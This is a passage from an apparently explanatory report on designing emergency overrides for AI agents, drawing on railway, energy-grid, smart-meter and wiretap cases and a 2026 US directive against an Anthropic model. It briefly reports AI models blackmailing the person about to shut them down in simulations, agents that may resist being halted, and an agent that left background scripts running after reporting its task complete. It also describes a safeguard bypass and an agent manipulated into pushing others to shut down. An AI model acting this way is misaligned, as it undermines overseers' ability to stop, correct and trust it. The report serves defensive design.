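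Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that the authorities accused two people of sending the stop signal three times on a Sunday morning. One was a police officer, although sending the signal required no police access. The signal would have made the trains brake whatever the sender's motive, which was unclear. Railway staff said they heard the Russian national anthem over their radios, which suggested sabotage, but a prank was more likely according to a leading cybersecurity website.

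PKP PLK, which runs the railway network, said that passengers had been in no danger. In *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, the company also said that radio-stop was not part of its traffic control system. Someone who could make trains brake therefore could not also set a signal or move a track switch, so the wrongful stops were disruptive but fairly safe.

The signal was open to so many people because a driver who sees a car stuck on a level crossing must stop an oncoming train at once, and a login that fails at that moment could kill people. Before the incidents, Poland had planned to replace its analogue radios with GSM-R, a digital system that authenticates the devices using it. This is a better remedy than restricting the signal to a few senior dispatchers, because it makes drivers harder for outsiders to imitate without taking away any driver's power to stop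 trains. Commands to AI agents need authentication for the same reason.

### Poland's energy sites: removing one override and locking another

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, investigated, and its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the attack as the first on the country's energy sector with a purely destructive aim.

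Regional grid operators held the override at the wind and solar farms, which they supervised remotely. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attackers entered through firewalls that accepted a password without a second check. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have opened many of them. The attackers then wrecked the devices that relayed the grid operators' commands. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer control them remotely. To shut down a wind farm quickly, an operator would have had to send someone there.

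Accounts of the danger differ. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. At the larger heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data.

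The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how, at around seven in the morning, attackers switched industrial controllers into stop mode and set a password that kept staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. About half an hour later, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The attackers stayed in the network for more than two hours after that, but customers never lost heat. The resets shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, which investigators could not recover.

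The attackers reached this plant from a wind farm through a private mobile network, which a grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. The network let any connected device contact any other, and a device at the heat plant still had its factory password. The two sites had no other connection, so a channel meant for supervision gave the attackers their path between them. If a health regulator had a direct line to the scheduling agent in every hospital, someone who broke into one hospital's systems might use that line to reach the rest. The regulator could reduce this risk by blocking connections between hospitals and accepting only a few kinds of message on the line.

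As at Petro Rabigh, staff at the heat plant first blamed an ordinary fault. Contractors were doing maintenance, so managers assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. It now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, to isolate devices on private mobile networks from each other, and to treat any network they do not control as no more trustworthy than the internet. Its surveys found the same faulty set-up at many Polish organisations. The Record reports that the attacks disclosed in January were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska has not named a culprit for the attack on the smaller heat plant.

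### Smart meters: an off switch in every home

In 2010 Britain was preparing to replace some 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters that a company could switch off remotely. *Who controls the off switch?*, a paper by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of the University of Cambridge, calls the remote switch a "strategic vulnerability", according to The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins*.

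Anderson and Fuloria argue that smart meters give attackers who want to hurt a country an easier way to cut off its electricity. Previously, attackers had to target power stations, transmission lines or substations, which their owners defend increasingly well. Now, whoever controls the switching commands, the meters' software updates and the cryptographic keys that authenticate both could disconnect millions of homes. An attacker who could install new software might also lock the energy company out, and engineers would then have to visit every house.

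Many parties would want access to the switch. Energy suppliers wanted it so that they could move customers who did not pay onto prepayment without sending anyone to the house. The companies that run the network are interested in using it to cut demand at busy times, and a government might want to ration power in a shortage. Anderson and Fuloria list hostile governments, terrorists and militant environmental groups among the attackers who would want it. Each legitimate user has a reasonable case for access, but granting it gives attackers another set of staff and computers to target.

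Their first remedy is shared control, borrowed from nuclear command, in which no organisation can send the dangerous command alone. An attacker would then have to compromise at least two organisations to disconnect the country. The second is local override, which would let people restore the supply at the meter even if the central computers had cut it off. They also suggest limiting how many meters anyone could switch off in a given time, and holding backup keys for recovery after a theft.

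The two main remedies are shared control, which makes a mass disconnection harder to start, and local override, which lets customers restore their own power if one happens. But local override also defeats some of the switch's legitimate purposes. A customer who owes money could turn the power back on, and if thousands of homes did so during a planned power cut, the whole grid might fail. An override that works only after a delay, or only for a low level of supply, would be a reasonable compromise.

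Britain kept the remote switch but put it under a form of shared control. To disconnect a home, a supplier must sign the command, and the company that runs the national meter network must add its own cryptographic code. Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, described these protections in 2016, along with a check that holds back commands when their number is unusually high. Households cannot overrule a disconnection, because the supplier must permit reconnection before someone at home can press a button to restore the power. The button press protects against a cooker coming back on in an empty kitchen. Dutch network operators went further and left the remote switch out of later meters.

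A developer's power to cut off its model resembles the meter switch more than the refinery's safety controller, since one command can reach thousands of customers. The British design suggests letting the developer halt one hospital's agent alone but requiring a second organisation to approve a halt for all the developer's customers. Requiring approval would delay a mass halt when the model itself is dangerous, which is a serious drawback. Limiting how many customers a halt can affect per minute would cause less delay, but some dangerous agents would still run longer.

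### Wiretaps and the dispute over lawful access

Police in many countries can order a telephone company to copy a suspect's calls, so the company's exchanges contain equipment for doing this. The equipment lets officials into a system rather than letting them stop it, but securing it is similar to securing a stop function, because both must work quickly for authorised people and not work for anyone else.

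From around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics until March 2005, unknown intruders copied the calls of about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. They hid software in the network's exchanges that used a call-copying function built in by the manufacturer, Ericsson. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing lawful wiretaps, so nobody at the company was using the function or watching it. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains that the intruders were discovered because an update to their software prevented some text messages from arriving. Vodafone then removed the hidden software before the police could trace whoever was listening. In 2008 Greece tightened its law on the secrecy of telephone calls.

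Salt Typhoon, a group that American officials link to the Chinese government, broke into many more companies. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the intruders had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A list of the people under surveillance would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it would show which of its spies the FBI has noticed. The case shows that wiretap systems are worth attacking, but not that they caused the breach, since officials have not said that the intruders got in through them.

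American regulators have not settled on a remedy. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law that makes telephone companies support wiretaps also requires them to secure their networks. The commission withdrew the ruling in November, under new leadership.

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Anderson and fourteen other security researchers, had warned of such problems. American and British officials had asked for "exceptional access" to encrypted messages and devices, meaning a guaranteed way for investigators to read them. The researchers made three main technical objections. First, secure messaging services delete their keys soon after use so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages, but exceptional access would require someone to keep a way of reading them. Second, the extra machinery would complicate the software and create new places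 for mistakes. Third, whoever stored the access keys would become an extremely attractive target. The researchers also asked which governments would qualify, since a company that opens its service to one country's police will face the same demand from others.

Supporters of lawful access reply that having no access is also dangerous. William Barr, then US attorney general, argued in a 2019 speech that encryption was shielding serious criminals, and that society should accept a slightly higher risk to ordinary consumer products so that police could investigate those criminals. He also noted that technology companies already guard powerful keys, including those for software updates. In 2018 Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that a messaging company that received a lawful order would secretly add an investigator to a conversation, which would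 not require a government master key. Critics objected that users could no longer trust the app to show who was reading their messages, and that anyone who compromised the company could misuse the same feature.

The objection about keeping keys hardly applies to an AI kill switch, because a stop command doesn't have to reveal anyone's data. The objection about attractive targets does apply, and so does the question of which governments would qualify. Barr's point about update keys also applies, because a developer can already cut off its own model. A law that makes the developer carry out a verified government order therefore adds less risk than one that gives an official a button connected directly to the servers. But the more a government asks for beyond stopping, such as copies of the agent's messages or the power to rewrite its instructions, the more the arrangement resembles the Athens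 case.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of these cases isolates the effect of the number of holders. Thousands of people could legitimately stop a Polish train, but the trains also accepted unauthenticated signals, so nobody can tell how much of the disruption was due to the number of holders. In Athens, intruders exploited a wiretap function that nobody was legitimately using. All six controllers that shut down at Petro Rabigh had the same flaw, so a seventh of the same model would not have helped. The three Ukrainian electricity companies each had their own operators, and the attackers reached all three companies on the same day. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare similar systems that differ mainly in the number of holders, and count failed attacks as well as successful ones. Companies rarely disclose successful attacks, and they disclose failed ones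 even less often.

The known cases are also an unusual sample, because several were discovered through luck or an attacker's mistake. Triton's bugs set off the safety controllers, and undelivered text messages exposed the Athens wiretaps. Investigators could trace the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant partly because one old router had kept its logs through a reset. Other intruders may have similar access without anyone noticing, so the known cases probably understate how often attackers reach such functions.

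Industrial equipment differs from AI in ways that make these cases a poor guide. Perez treats stopping a process plant, a railway and an AI agent as separate problems. A plant must shut down in the right order, and a railway must halt activity across a network. Several firms control an AI agent. The agent may also resist being halted, which makes the case for keeping the stop function out of its reach stronger than it is for a furnace.

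Speed matters as well. Staff at the smaller Polish plant began restoring it after about half an hour, soon enough to keep the radiators warm. In that time an agent could send thousands of messages and reassign every bed in the hospital, so a person who has to notice the problem, find a telephone and persuade someone else may be too slow. An automatic stop would be faster, but as at Petro Rabigh, somebody must protect the rules that trigger it.

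Unlike a refinery turbine, an AI agent can be copied, so stopping it on one server may leave a copy running on another. Copying also helps defenders. If attackers corrupt the agent but cannot reach its backup, the hospital can load a clean version from that backup, much as the Polish plant did with its controllers.

Restarting an AI system can be far quicker than restarting a plant. Petro Rabigh took a week to restart after its first shutdown and ten days after its second. Anthropic took almost three weeks to fully restore access to the two models it withdrew in June 2026, but Perez attributes that delay to the government's order and the work of blocking a way around the safeguards, not to the machinery. The hospital's agent could be running again within minutes. A quick restart makes a wrongful stop less disruptive but a justified one easier to undo, so the hospital should check who is asking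 to restart the agent at least as carefully as who is asking to stop it.

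## Assessing how override holders can be coerced

Checking who is asking to stop or restart the hospital's agent keeps out impostors but cannot detect coercion, because a night manager who is being threatened still uses her own password, phone and voice. Stronger authentication can even put her in more danger, because a criminal who can no longer stop the agent with a stolen password has more reason to threaten her.

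The coercer may instead want her to keep the agent running. This is harder to notice than a forced stop, because a stop leaves a blank screen that people will ask about, while keeping the agent running requires no command. Her colleagues may not learn that she wanted to stop it until after a patient has been harmed. The hospital can make such pressure easier to notice by requiring her to record a decision after every serious alarm, including a decision to leave the agent running, and by sending that record to someone her director does not manage.

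Coercers can use the law, commercial or political pressure, or threats against individuals. The best documented forced stop of an AI model resulted from a legal order.

### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with added filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told the White House that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

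An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that there was a national security threat. Both accounts may be true. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline, and took effect immediately. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

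Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and the Miami Herald reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

Anthropic could still serve Americans. But under export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic could not serve a Canadian using Fable in Chicago, or even its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A holder can carry out an order only as narrowly as its controls allow.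 If the hospital cannot stop its agent on one ward alone, it will have to stop the agent on every ward to obey an order about one.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over bypasses this narrow, no leading company could release a new model. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

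Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it ran those tests itself. Its later account also said that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could do the same.

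In the government's view, Anthropic did not take a warning seriously. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites an account in which officials called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging". Officials may have had another reason, since a source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that they also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

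On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

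By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless programming requests than before. The company says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for withdrawing the model is weaker.

### Public protection or power without rules

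The directive was arguably a lawful measure to protect the public. The warning came from an investor with a financial reason to keep quiet. Officials made a request before issuing an order, relied on an existing statute, and lifted the controls within three weeks. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority at least plausible. Lutnick had cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the technology, and the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis.

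The same two sources explain what was irregular about the order. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It adds that a worldwide ban covering every foreigner had no precedent. Rozenshtein describes the letter as "standardless" and based on disputed facts and personality conflicts, and wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Officials had not published the order or their reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would persuade him to lift the restrictions and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

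Both readings can be right, because officials can respond to a real danger with a power that has no settled rules. Even then, the lack of rules matters to an override holder. On that Friday afternoon, Anthropic had little way of telling whether it faced an emergency, a misunderstanding or a grudge.

The courts did not settle the question either. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

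### Pressure from customers and politicians

Officials can get a similar result without an order. In late June, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez notes that the company complied under protest and that the request rested on voluntary agreements. OpenAI was delaying a launch, not halting a running system, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios after the directive.

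A customer can pressure an override holder not to order a stop without making any threat, if the holder depends on the customer's money. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. All seven astronauts died. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed the recommendation "to accommodate a major customer".

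In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the customer was also the government. The company's terms for military users barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second option would have used the law to force inaction, since Anthropic would have had to keep serving uses it considered unsafe. The company refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk.

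### Whether a supplier can switch off a deployed model

The Pentagon said it feared a wrongful stop after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding. It also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" or other technical means of controlling its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April.

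The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in August, finding that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" back-door access to its technology once a national security system is using it. The company's ban on the two uses was only a contractual promise that it could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see what the department did with Claude. A monitor on the military version recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the monitor could not intervene. The government first relied on the supposed back door, then backed away from the claim. That retreat is strong evidence that there was no back door, because the Pentagon had much to gain by proving there was one. The judge also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

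A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under a different and broader statute. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered the kill switch argument by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two of the three judges thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not at a supplier openly enforcing its terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

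The two rulings are consistent on the technical point, because a supplier may be unable to stop the model a customer is running but still able to change the next one. A supplier's choices can also obstruct a customer unintentionally. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

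Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because it controlled the public's access. How much a coercer gains by pressuring the developer therefore depends on where the model runs. If the hospital's agent calls a model on the developer's servers, anyone who can coerce the developer can stop the agent. If the hospital runs its own copy, coercing the developer achieves little for now, but the developer also can't help if the copy turns out to be dangerous.

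### A sanction that crossed a border

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies from providing services to the person named. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many Europeans concluded that the US government could disable a European institution through its software supplier.

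Microsoft disputed that. The company said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never ceased or suspended its services to the court itself. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the point in June. The public statements do not make clear who decided to disconnect the official, or whether anyone could have refused.

The stop stayed narrow partly because an email system keeps each person's account separate. Anthropic, by contrast, had no record of its users' nationality. But the threat to the court extended beyond what was stopped. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. A hospital in the EU that uses an American model is exposed to the same threat, even if no European authority wants its agent stopped.

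### Threats to individuals

Criminals have often attacked people who hold cryptocurrency keys. Like override holders, these people have a secret that lets them do something valuable immediately. On 21 January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland and his partner from their home in central France. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices that protect cryptocurrency keys from hackers. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another Ledger co-founder. Police freed the couple within about two days.

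In May, masked men in Paris tried to drag the daughter of Pierre Noizat, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Paymium, into a van. She, her partner and passers-by fought them off. The same month, a man escaped from a New York house where prosecutors allege captors had tortured him for weeks to get his bitcoin password.

These cases show that attackers will target a holder's family and colleagues, and that a well-protected device does not protect its owner. They are weaker evidence of how often anyone would threaten the hospital's night manager. A thief who obtains a cryptocurrency key can take the money immediately, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. An attacker who stops a scheduling agent makes no money unless they can also extort the hospital or profit from the disruption, and staff can restart the agent. The holder of a switch that affects millions of people is a more likely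 target. In simulations, AI models have also blackmailed the person about to shut them down.

### Defences against orders and pressure

A government finds it harder to command every override holder if some of them are abroad. If an American official forbids the developer to stop a dangerous model, a holder in Switzerland might still stop it. But this works only if the Swiss holder has technical control that the developer cannot remove, and the Swiss government could then coerce that holder. Having holders abroad also does little to prevent a forced shutdown when the model runs on American servers. Microsoft has tried to address that problem by promising to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it ever had to suspend its services. It also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend them.

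It is harder for officials to disguise a grudge as an emergency when they publish their reasons. Just Security argued that the Commerce Department could have ended speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and what Anthropic had to do about it. When an explanation would teach attackers the technique that worries officials, the officials could publish a summary and give the details to an independent reviewer with a security clearance.

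An order with a short expiry date forces officials to justify it again. Lutnick's order had no expiry date, so Anthropic had to negotiate its way out. Officials can renew an order every three days without much thought, so each renewal should require fresh evidence or a more senior signature. Expiry should also end only the obligation to comply. If an order to halt the hospital's agent lapses overnight, the agent should stay halted until someone at the hospital decides it can safely start booking operations again.

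It is difficult to get a quick review from ordinary courts. Anthropic filed its Washington case against the Pentagon on 9 March 2026 and lost on 25 September, 200 days later, even though the judges had agreed to hurry. In April they had refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case was pending, weighing one company's financial losses against the military's needs during a war. The June directive lasted less than three weeks, so a useful review would have to take days. The AI Kill Switch Act aims for that speed, but it would leave the order in force during the review.

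A delay before non-urgent orders take effect gives the holder time to call a lawyer and check the facts. But the person giving the order will usually call it urgent. Hegseth's department cited urgency when it skipped advance notice to Anthropic, yet it allowed up to 180 days for removing the company's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency that justified skipping notice, while the judges in Washington accepted that the department needed to move quickly. A designer can avoid some of that argument by defining urgency in advance, for example as a threat to life within 24 hours, and by limiting what the system can do during the delay. The hospital's agent could keep proposing beds while people confirm them.

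### Defences for the person with the password

A duress signal lets a threatened person call for help while appearing to obey. The night manager might have a second password that opens the same screen but silently alerts security. The signal works best when an intruder tells her to leave the agent running, because she can enter the second password and a colleague elsewhere can stop the agent. It works badly if he forces her to stop the agent, since he can check the ward screens to see whether it has stopped. She also has to remember a rarely used password while terrified, and an intruder who has heard of duress codes may punish her if he suspects she used one. The signal doesn't help against a court order either, since pretending to comply could be a crime.

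Anonymity makes it harder to find someone to threaten. In August 2025, after the kidnappings, France began letting company directors hide their home addresses in the public business register. But insiders can still leak such information. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy customers' details, including home addresses. The hospital could rotate the duty so that few people know who holds it on a given night. It should still make public which office holds the authority, because patients and regulators need to know which body can stop the agent and is accountable for doing so.

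### When a second holder helps

Suppose a coercer has an independent one-in-ten chance of success against each of two holders. If either holder can stop the agent alone, a coercer who wants it stopped needs to force only one of them to act and has a 19% chance of success. A coercer who wants it to keep running must prevent both from acting and has a 1% chance. If both holders must agree to a stop, the chances are 1% for forcing a stop and 19% for preventing one. Adding a second holder therefore makes one kind of coercion harder and the other easier, and larger quorums involve the same trade-off.

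The 1% figure depends on the two holders being independent. One director can pressure both if they work for the same hospital, and one letter from the Commerce Department can bind both if they are American companies. Friendship can also make them less independent. Balland's kidnappers needed his colleague only to care what happened to Balland, not to fear for himself. A second holder who would approve anything to save the night manager gives her little protection, which is a reason to choose someone who doesn't know her and to let that person refuse without learning who is in danger.

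A second override holder deters only coercers who know that one exists. A kidnapper who believes the night manager can stop the agent by herself may seize her before he learns otherwise. The hospital should therefore announce which actions require two people but keep the holders' names private.

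## Choosing what the emergency override does and what happens by default

Once the hospital has decided who may stop its scheduling agent and which orders need two people, it has to decide what an order does and what happens if no order comes. These choices affect how much damage a wrongful stop causes, how easily a needed stop can fail, and how much an attacker gains from a stolen password or key.

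### Defining a safe state

The EU AI Act does not define "safe state", so the hospital has to write its own definition. It should do so before choosing how to stop the agent, because a halted machine can still be dangerous.

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a driver parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. According to Perez, the driver set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on air brakes, which lose pressure unless a locomotive is running. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. With the engine off, the air brakes lost pressure and the train rolled downhill and derailed in the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

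The hospital should start with the services that depend on the agent and decide what condition to leave each one in, who takes over and how long that person can cope. It might decide that operations confirmed for the next 24 hours go ahead, every patient keeps their current bed, unconfirmed requests go onto a printed list, and a coordinator takes over within 15 minutes. Two coordinators may manage by hand overnight but not for a week, so the hospital should also plan when to postpone non-urgent operations.

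Next, the hospital should check what the safe state depends on. If the list comes from the server that staff shut down to stop the agent, they won't be able to print it. Staff should also be able to confirm, without asking the agent, that it has stopped.

The right state can change with the circumstances. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Stopping some systems does little to make anyone safe. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days to recover, so the country would need stored water as well as a stop button.

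### Full halt or graded limits

In December 2023, the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. The hospital could also build a range of limits. The mildest would let the agent only propose bookings, which staff would confirm. A stricter one would stop it from making or cancelling bookings at all. Above that, the hospital could cut off the agent's access to records and messages, and finally shut it down.

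Graded limits make wrongful stops less harmful. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tested agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Blocking the agents' messages for ten minutes would have given the owner time to find out.

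Mild limits will probably produce more wrongful stops, though, because holders will use them on weaker evidence. Acting on weaker evidence is often sensible. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most of an agent's violations three or four steps before they happened, when the evidence was still weak but a small restriction could have prevented the harm.

A stop is more likely to fail if a holder chooses a limit that is too weak. The hospital can reduce that risk by having the next stricter limit take effect automatically if nobody confirms within five minutes that the harmful behaviour has ended.

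A stolen credential becomes less useful to a thief only if each limit on the agent requires its own permission. A ward manager's login might let her restrict the agent to making proposals on her ward, while shutting it down requires the night manager's login. If one login controls every level, a thief will choose a full halt.

### One site or several

Someone can stop an agent at any of six sites, but stopping it at one may leave work running elsewhere. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep monitoring a file. Ash started two background scripts with no end point and reported that the setup was complete. Stopping the model would have left both scripts running.

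Stopping an AI system at several sites at once makes the stop less likely to fail. Axios reports that Salesforce's kill switch, for instance, halts an agent and also blocks the credentials it needs. But a wrongful stop at several sites takes longer to reverse, because someone has to restore each site and check that they still work together.

How much harm a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on how the hospital links its sites. If each site has its own login, a thief with one login can stop only one site, but a night manager may have to enter four passwords while the agent cancels operations. A single command that stops every site is faster for both the manager and the thief. A reasonable compromise is to let one command stop one agent at every site, but no other agents.

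### Immediate or sequenced

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes a stop that cuts power immediately from one that brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power. The hospital's equivalent of a controlled stop would be to save the queue of requests, print the list, and hand it to the coordinator before shutting down the agent's program.

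Stopping an agent in a sequence of steps makes a wrongful stop less damaging and easier to reverse. It also increases the risk of a failed stop, because a dangerous agent has more time to act and more steps can go wrong. A thief who steals the power to order a sequenced stop gains less than one who can cut everything off abruptly, especially if other holders can see the sequence begin and cancel it. But someone who wants a dangerous agent to keep running can then try to steal a credential for cancelling.

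The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by immediately revoking the agent's power to change anything. The agent can then do little harm while staff save the queue and hand over the work. These steps also need a deadline, after which the program shuts down even if a jammed printer has kept staff from finishing.

### Local or remote

Perez describes an imaginary kitchen in which an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The child could use a switch on the wall but not a stop that requires a login. A physical button on a hospital ward also needs no login, and it works when the network is down if someone is there to press it. The button can't stop the model, which runs on the developer's servers, but it can cut the agent's connection to the hospital's booking system.

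People will sometimes press such a button by mistake or as a prank, but each wrongful stop affects only one hospital. An attacker has no password to steal and would have to enter the building. A remote control can stop the agent when nobody on site has noticed the danger, and it can stop thousands of agents at once. That reach also makes a remote credential much more valuable to an attacker, who can use it from another country.

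A local control that only sends a request to someone who can act needs to show that the request has arrived. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track. If the ward button only alerts the night manager, a light should show that she has received the alert, and the connection should close automatically if she doesn't answer.

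### Authenticating an order

Suppose that after a train crash the city's emergency office wants the agent to stop assigning beds on three wards. The office should send its order to a gate, a small program that runs on a separate server and controls the agent's credentials. The gate checks the order before carrying it out.

The gate first checks who issued the order. The office signs the order digitally with a private key that only it holds, and the gate checks the signature with a matching public key, which the hospital obtained from the office in person months earlier. A familiar voice, email address or display name is not enough. The sender may also be an AI agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow a set of rules that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash tried to manipulate other agents into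 shutting down.

The gate then checks its list to see whether this holder may order this action. The list might allow the emergency office to limit bed assignments but not to restart anything. Someone who steals the office's key can order only the actions the list allows the office.

The order must also be new, because an attacker who recorded a genuine stop order during a drill in March could send it again in July, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the gate can send the office a random number, which the office includes in the order before signing it. This requires messages in both directions, which may be impossible on a damaged network. Alternatively, the office can include the time and a serial number, and the gate can reject anything old or repeated. The hospital might accept a time and serial number for a stop but insist on the random number for a restart, because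 delaying a restart is usually less dangerous.

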